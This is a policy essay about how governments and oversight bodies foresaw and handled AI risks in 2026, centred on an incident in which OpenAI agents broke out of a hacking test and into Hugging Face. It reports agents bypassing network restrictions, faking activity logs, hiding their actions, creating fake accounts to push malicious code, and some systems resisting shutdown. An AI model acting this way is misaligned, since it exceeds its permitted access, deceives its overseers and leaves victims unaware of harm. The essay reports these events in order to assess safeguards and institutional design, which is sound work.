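A country can recognise a risk and still prepare badly for it. British planners had ranked a pandemic among the gravest national risks for years before Covid-19. But they planned mainly for influenza, and the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

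People identified broad categories of AI risk decades ago, but the details can still surprise them. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) found in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* that experts still cite worries raised by 1972, including loss of control, political misuse and cut-throat international competition. They also warn that if general-purpose AI keeps improving quickly, it may be impossible to predict every risk from using it in different industries.

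### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British academic David Collingridge, describes the main difficulty. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Cities had grown up around the car before the larger problems became obvious.

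Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The dilemma is less severe for some AI products than it was for cars. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it can't withdraw one that people have downloaded. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Many will soon find it hard to give up.

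Collingridge expected forecasts to keep failing, so he recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct once they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that could mean a rule that expires after two years unless a legislature renews it.

### Who has to respond to a warning

Several bodies now look for AI risks on the public's behalf, but in most cases nobody has to respond to what they find.

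| Body | What it produces | Who must respond | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A review of the evidence, most recently in February 2026 | Nobody | No deadline |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Annual reports and briefs on emerging issues | Nobody, though governments discuss its findings | No deadline; next discussion in May 2027 |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Advice, and formal alerts about particular models | The EU AI Office | Two weeks after a complete alert |
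| White House science council | A report on AI risks | Nobody named | No deadline reported |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Studies of possible disruptions | Nobody | No deadline |
| Finnish government | A report on the future in each parliamentary term | Parliament | No fixed date |

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Governments nominated experts to comment on the drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. This probably makes it easier to write frankly, since no government has to promise anything before publication. It also lets every government welcome the report without acting on it.

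The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members for three years. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Governments therefore get two of their main scientific assessments partly from the same person, so a mistake in one could easily appear in the other.

At the launch of the panel's preliminary report in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). But the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. A minister with no technical staff may accept the warning and still not know how to respond.

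The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. But the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk but does not recommend any of their methods.

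The panel can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its findings should also inform the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The meeting comes eight months after the brief, and even then no government will have to say what it has done. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI.

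How a panel describes a risk affects who prepares for it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel's brief treats a company's poor security as a mystery about the model. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because it had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. If they are right, courts should make companies pay, and governments shouldn't wait for researchers to fix the model. The panel does note in its brief that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Liability may do little about agents that hide their actions, because victims can't sue over harm they don't know about.

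Of these bodies, only the EU's panel can set a deadline for someone else. The AI Act lets it send a "qualified alert" to the EU AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires a majority of members to agree, or 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model.

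The AI Office can also close the alert without acting. If the office asks for more information, the deadline moves, because the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel provides that information. The panel can ask for a company's documents if a third of its members agree, but the office can refuse the request. The panel therefore depends on the office for much of its evidence and for any action. The legal test is also hard to meet early on, when experts may have good reason to worry but can't yet point to a concrete risk from a particular model.

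The Commission was slow to appoint the panel. Officials planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year from August 2025, until the Commission got its full powers, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). But the experts took up their posts only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months.

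The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that panel members have since supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to answer for every case in which a model breached containment and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account doesn't mention any formal alert.

AP reported in November that President Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. AP mentioned no deadline or commitment to act on the findings. David Sacks, who opposes a new AI regulator, serves on the council. His membership doesn't disqualify the report, but it is a reason to check whether the report discusses risks that would be a good reason to regulate AI.

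Some governments also have horizon-scanning units that look well beyond AI. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, a federal foresight unit, ranked 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact, and estimated when each might arrive. The top-ranked disruption was a world in which people can't tell what is true, which the unit estimated might arrive within three years. The exercise covered the first two tasks well, but no department had to produce a plan.

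In Finland, each government writes a report on the future, and a permanent parliamentary committee prepares Parliament's response. This forces politicians to discuss the long term, but a discussion every four years is too slow to keep up with AI agents.

Britain links some risks to preparation more directly, by making a lead department responsible for planning for each emergency on its national risk register. But the 2023 register classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow-moving danger to be handled separately. That made sense for job losses, but much less for a rogue AI agent, which can cause harm within hours.

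### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own body for this kind of work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress created it in 1972, after arguments over a supersonic airliner in which members had relied heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees requested studies, staff consulted outside experts and interested groups, and the final report set out the options without recommending one.

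The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports. One from 1983 found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The report was not binding, so the five-year delay was Congress's choice.

Republicans won both houses in November 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. The OTA, with a budget of about $22 million and roughly 140 permanent staff, was an easy target. Congress stopped funding it, and it closed in September 1995. But Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so a new appropriation could bring it back.

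Critics said the OTA duplicated the work of other congressional agencies and the National Academies. They also said its studies, which often took 18 months or more, could arrive after the vote they were meant to inform. Some Republicans thought it was biased, partly because of a 1984 paper that was very sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence.

The OTA's defenders replied that Congress had lost a rare source of advice that both parties could use. They credited one study, on the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers, with saving $368 million, enough to fund the OTA for more than 16 years at its final budget. It's hard to prove that the study alone saved the money, but even a tenth of that sum would have funded the office for more than a year.

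The complaint about speed is the most serious one for AI. A study that Congress requested in January 2025 might have appeared in July 2026, as OpenAI was disclosing the break-in. But a staff that had spent those 18 months studying AI agents could have briefed members the same afternoon. The OTA also worked mainly on what committees asked about, so it would have been better at explaining a known risk than at finding one that nobody in Congress had noticed.

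Another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over some of this work and expanded its science and technology team in 2019. When the GAO makes a recommendation to a federal agency, the head of that agency must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what it has done, even if it has refused to follow the recommendation. But the GAO's technology assessments usually offer policy options instead of recommendations, so agencies often don't have to respond to the studies most likely to warn about AI.

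### How fast AI is improving

Judging when a risk will arrive is hard partly because AI has improved so quickly. Bengio and colleagues found that by late 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But test results before release didn't reliably predict how useful or risky a system would be in practice, a problem known as the "evaluation gap".

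Such fast progress is a good reason for planners to allow for dangerous abilities arriving early. It is weaker evidence about harm, because nobody has a long record of rogue agents or engineered diseases for estimating how often they will occur.

Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast. The scenarios ranged from stagnation to faster progress, and the group called it plausible that AI progress would slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but the range is so wide that a finance minister could use it to justify almost any budget.

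Preparing for a risk doesn't always require an exact probability. Suppose a response team costs £40 million a year and would halve the damage from a £10 billion incident. The team would save £5 billion if the incident happened, so it is worth funding if the chance of the incident is above 0.8% a year. An expert who puts that chance at 2% and another who puts it at 20% should therefore both support the team.

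### What official reports said before July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair test of whether any body can see AI risks coming, because people had already discussed the fairly specific risk of agents getting out of a test environment. There had also been a small early sign in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model, faced with a broken hacking exercise, had found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, and the model didn't reach anyone else's computers.

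The UK institute was testing for related dangers by April 2025, when it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models could obtain computing power, copy themselves and keep running. It concluded that models didn't yet pose a credible threat of doing all this on their own, but could manage many of the steps and were improving quickly.

The International AI Safety Report was too reassuring about loss of control, but in the February 2026 summary Bengio and colleagues warned that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so developers might miss dangerous capabilities before release. Their warning came close to what happened five months later, but they presented it mainly as a reason to distrust test results, so a reader could easily have worried about releasing a model after the test and not about running the test.

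Bengio was more specific at a panel discussion on 20 February. He said a key emerging risk was agents that could use credentials and the internet and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore's digital minister and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK institute, were on the panel, so officials from at least two governments heard the warning in person.

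The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, said there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, Rudaw reported. At the time, the public didn't know that OpenAI's agents had been getting around their network restrictions since May.

So official bodies had identified the risk in general terms, and at least one expert had described its main elements, but none of them predicted that it would happen that summer. There is little public evidence that any government had prepared for it. The EU's scientific panel was weeks old, and the AI Office didn't yet have its enforcement powers. Britain didn't fund its agentic unit until October.

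A more precise forecast would probably have made little difference. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the UN brief found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A company could have checked all of these ordinary precautions without knowing when an agent would try to escape, and a government could have asked it to.

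### Detecting harm quickly instead of predicting it

Some people conclude that governments should spend less on prediction and more on noticing trouble and dealing with it. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's resilience view and Collingridge's own advice. Airlines learn a lot from near misses that nobody predicted. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to spot every emerging pattern. If ten companies each have one odd failure, each may dismiss it as a fluke, but someone who sees all ten reports could recognise a common cause.

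The case for detecting incidents is strong when they happen often and do limited damage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are likely to recur. A good system for reporting and investigating these incidents would be useful whatever the forecasters thought.

But authorities may not learn of an incident unless a company reports it. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This was better than learning from the news, but it relied on the companies noticing the incidents and choosing to report them. An open letter that Uuk summarises objects that the AI Act's toughest duties rest on companies' own declarations, and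 asks the EU to develop the capacity to check them. The Commission has also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If agents get better at hiding what they do, detection will become less reliable as it becomes more important.

Detection also comes too late to prevent some harms. Once an engineered virus is spreading, a fast response can save many lives but can't undo the release. Job losses are hard to detect for a different reason, which is that no single event draws attention to them. To tell whether AI has cut the number of trainee accountants, a government needs reliable figures from before the fall, so someone must have thought to count them in advance.

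To respond quickly to an incident, a government must already have hired investigators, secured a legal right to the logs and decided who can order a shutdown at any hour. The Commission took more than a year to appoint its scientific panel after setting the rules for it. A government that starts hiring on the day of an incident will be too late to respond to it, and perhaps to the next one.

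## How the existing bodies performed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several times in 2026 when governments had to rely on the oversight they already had. The US centre had expert testers but no authority over anyone. The UK institute had money and early access to models, but no legal powers. The EU AI Office gained strong legal powers in August and had about three dozen people to evaluate frontier models.

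### The US centre loses its voice

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Congress never wrote its duties into law, so a commerce secretary could change them without a vote. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. After that, the centre continued to test models, draft voluntary standards and act as the industry's main contact in government.

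It could still get results when a company was willing. In 2025 it found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its user, and built an attack that got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of the company's own account. A legal order would hardly have produced a faster fix, but OpenAI had good reasons of its own to fix a product it was already selling, so this was an easy test of a voluntary arrangement.

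In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. Four days later the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced him. In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

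In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. Around the same time, the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but not the centre.

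The government may have had good reasons to keep some results secret, since details of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But the halt also covered results that could have helped a hospital choose between two models. OpenAI and other companies defended the centre. A tester that companies want to keep may be too gentle with them, though OpenAI may have preferred civilians it knew to security officials who might delay its releases.

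### The order against Mythos and Fable

That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested at least one of the models only days earlier, so its work should have had a better chance of affecting this decision than any other government decision.

Transformer found that the centre had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle between people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Officials briefed Fall on what the technology could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. The centre also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

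Accounts differ even on what the dispute was about. Transformer links the episode to growing awareness of cybersecurity risks, while Financial Express cites a report that the restrictions followed a quarrel involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Since the centre could no longer publish its assessments, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the models were dangerous enough to justify the order, or whether lifting it was safe.

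The episode suggests that the United States lacked more than legal power. The Commerce Department had enough power to stop two models at about 90 minutes' notice. It also employed some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nothing required the people using that power to consult them.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, took over as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. By early November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to AP.

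Some people think this could help the centre, because being closer to Trump might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since the White House ignored the centre in June, when it was nominally independent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. They could both be right, as officials might start listening to the centre while the public learns even less about what it finds.

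### What the UK institute found

The UK institute can't compel companies either, but its work left a clearer public record. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that the US centre found. The companies write these documents themselves, and the administration may have kept some American findings secret, so the true gap between the two bodies could be smaller.

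Developers seem to act on the specific weaknesses the institute reports. From May 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools that OpenAI doesn't release to the public, and OpenAI used the results to improve the safeguards. Cases in which the institute's results made a company delay a release are harder to find. A delay could lose a company customers, whereas fixing a safeguard takes some engineers' time.

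The institute's broader warnings had less effect. In May 2026 it published tests of the longest hacking tasks the leading models could reliably finish. That length had been doubling about every five months since late 2024. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, reported that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Two months after the tests were published, OpenAI ran hacking tests without the monitoring it used on much of its other work, and its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

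The institute had a limited view of that danger. Its voluntary agreements give it access to models before companies deploy them, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The institute could measure how well a forthcoming product could hack, but it had no obvious way to find out how carefully OpenAI supervised a prototype.

The institute's own testing also went wrong. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. The institute had given the agents internet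 access as part of its normal procedure, so they hadn't escaped.

The institute detected the activity and published an account a week later, but Narayan gave it too much credit in telling The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". The most serious case involved fake GitHub accounts. In its own description of that case, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*, the institute credits an outsider, the maintainer of the targeted software project, who refused to approve the agent's malicious code. Government testers' experiments need the same supervision as companies' experiments do.

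In September the institute lost access to new models after the White House's request. It confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 at release (ANI's *Build machines that serve us*). On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

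### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of its own failure.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using forbidden internet access | That team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage | Security staff, who didn't grasp the wider problem |
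| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, probably by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and published its first account | Everyone; the European Commission had heard before publication |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed reports | Everyone, now including the missed signs from May |

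Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. What OpenAI told the US government is less clear. Two days after the disclosure, The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House's cyber office and OpenAI hadn't answered before publication. European officials may therefore have learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face before some US officials did, although both companies are American.

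The longest delay was inside OpenAI, where about eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day the company connected its agents with the break-in. This was partly because the people handling the July outage didn't understand the significance of what another team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI couldn't have reported a danger its managers hadn't recognised, but a duty to report near misses might still have helped, because somebody would have had to write up what happened in May and decide whether it counted as one.

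OpenAI ran the main investigation itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike and oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, produced an independent report on how the models had behaved. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had investigated, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Their access covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May.

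OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed that they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had broken company procedures. That may be true, but other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Public investigators with legal powers acted later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, about ten weeks after the disclosure. That same week, the Federal Trade Commission was reported to be stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face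 Incident*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, noted that policymakers depended on what the company chose to disclose.

No public body is known to have ordered OpenAI to do anything in July. The US centre and the UK institute had no power to, and the EU AI Office's powers were still 12 days from taking effect. The Commerce Department could perhaps have tried export controls again, but they would have been poorly suited to a prototype that only OpenAI used. OpenAI took the serious and costly steps of locking the model away and delaying some of its most advanced training, and it also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

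The problem was much larger than one break-in. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that the activity affected the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Education and the Department of Commerce, which is responsible for testing frontier models.

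The Super Intelligence Force came too late for any of this, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, said in October that developers must tell the government when problems arise. He also said officials wouldn't just "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work" (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). For now, officials still mostly depend on companies to come forward, because no general federal law requires AI companies to report incidents.

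### What companies have to report

California and the EU both have such a law, and OpenAI is subject to both.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What they must report | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen models; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
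| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher |

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law, SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, so most of the law's categories of reportable incident didn't apply. The closest was deception, since METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But that category excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring it out, and it requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because a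 hacking test isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. The state took a narrower view of the law, and a spokesperson said it wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Even a reportable incident might not become public for a long time. The state can share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The emergency office will start publishing summaries in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

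State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made that claim and had an interest in being proved right. But OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53.

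The European duty is broader, and the code of practice makes it more specific. Companies that sign the code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and had informed the Commission by the next day, so it would have met this deadline. The code would have made no difference in the eight weeks before 20 July. The AI Office couldn't have fined anyone in July for missing the deadline.

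Britain has no comparable duty for frontier developers. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan what reporting requirements existed, whether they were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### The EU AI Office's first four months

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Before that date, campaigners urged it to act early. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' handling of AI risk, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

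The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, citing a Commission spokesman, so at least some must have gone out before the 29th. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

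A company that ignores one of these requests or gives misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the office can take further action and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Commission some documents about their incidents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Officials asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission had replies from both companies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. This was 18 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

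On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It has fined neither company so far.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and any case will have to deal with that exemption. Some lawyers think it puts the summer's incidents beyond the law's reach. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also covers the dispute.

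This interpretation would let the office act against OpenAI, but only because the agents escaped. If another company ran the same test with equally poor supervision, the office couldn't act until that company's agents escaped too. The office would also have to show an effect on the EU market, which could be difficult because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them, as well as from selling them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that this duty covers only models already on the market, which the prototype never was. The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released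 it and some of its agents took part in the break-in.

Officials also have to consider Washington's reaction. Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under another law. The office's team is small for a legal fight with two of the world's best-funded companies, although the Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. The office may be choosing its first case slowly because a loss in court would weaken every later case.

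### What three cases can prove

The three bodies differed in too many ways for anyone to rank their designs from one year's results. The UK institute had a government that wanted it to succeed and far more money than the US centre. The EU AI Office had been using its powers for only four months. If the White House had supported the US centre in 2026, the centre's lack of legal authority might have mattered much less.

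The order against Mythos and Fable is enough to show that a government with good testers won't necessarily listen to them. The loss of access in September showed that voluntary agreements can fail even for a well-funded institute on good terms with the companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had warned that voluntary sharing with the US government would probably prove insufficient as openness became more costly for the companies (CNAS 2025). The warning carries some weight because it came before the events, although in Britain's case the pressure came from a government and not from the companies' own costs.

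Comparing each body with itself before and after a change is more informative than comparing it with the other two. The US centre had the same $10 million before and after June, so a shortage of money can't explain why its public reports stopped. The EU AI Office found the information that companies volunteered inadequate, and it got further answers after making formal requests. This is modest evidence that legal powers produce information that companies don't volunteer. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission said how complete the answers were.

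The public record probably makes testers look less useful than they are. The public hears about it when agents break into a company, but when a tester finds that a model will explain how to grow a pathogen and the developer quietly fixes it, nobody can say whether the fix prevented an attack. The UK institute could have prevented a disaster in 2025 without its own staff or anyone else knowing.

All three designs also had the same weakness. They focused mainly on the release of a model, either by testing it shortly beforehand or by regulating the company that put it on the market. OpenAI's prototype was never going to be released, so a body that examined only models awaiting release would still have had no reason to look at it, even with twice the staff and full legal powers.

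## What an adequate set of bodies would have to do

A public body would have needed the right to see models that companies were still training in order to examine OpenAI's prototype before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Many published proposals cover only part of the job. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders what they called a minimum. They wanted binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, no weakening of stronger state laws, and more examination of models before companies use them internally. These demands cover rules and testing well, but they leave open who would investigate an accident or respond to emergencies at any hour.

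### A specification

The table sets out what each of the seven functions needs. It covers only frontier models and leaves discrimination, lost jobs and market power to the agencies that already deal with them, because those problems require different expertise. The staff numbers are rough estimates for a country with about five frontier developers.

| Function | Information | Legal power | Staff | Independence | Test for an outsider |
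|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee risks | Incident reports, test results, companies' plans | To make a named official answer a warning | 10 | Can publish without a minister's approval | Did every warning get a written answer within 30 days? |
| Test models | Models in training and in internal use | To demand access | 180 | Takes no money directly from the company it is testing | What share of new frontier models did it test before anyone used them? |
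| Inform the public | All test results, including secret ones | To publish over a company's objection | 10 | Can publish results that embarrass the government | Do reports keep appearing after bad news? |
| Set rules | Evidence from tests and incidents | To bind every frontier developer | 50 | Gives public reasons for each rule | Can a company tell in advance whether it complies? |
| Enforce them | Documents, staff and logs | To inspect, fine and halt | 100 | Decision-makers have protected terms | How long did it take to get from a breach to an order? |
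| Investigate incidents | Logs, and a copy of the model as it was | To secure evidence, but not to punish | 40 | Separate from the regulator | Has it published a cause, and did the people responsible reply? |
| Respond to emergencies | Reports from companies and victims at any hour | To order a short halt at once | 30 | Can act without asking a minister | In a surprise drill, how soon does someone who can order a halt pick up? |

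Most of these tests need only dates and counts, so a journalist or a parliamentary committee could apply them. Counting disasters would be a worse test, because a quiet year might just be luck. Some of the tests are easy to game. For example, a body could claim to have tested every frontier model by defining "frontier" narrowly. The surprise drill is probably the hardest to fake.

### Investigators apart from the regulator

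The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Congress set it up in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. In 2024 it had about 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million. It can't order changes, but the transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days, and recipients accept more than 80% of them.

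Another reason to keep AI investigators separate is that government testers can cause incidents themselves. In July, agents in the UK institute's own tests took unauthorised actions on the internet, and the institute itself published the account of what had gone wrong. That account seems to have been frank, but the official report should come from an independent investigator, as it would after an airline crash.

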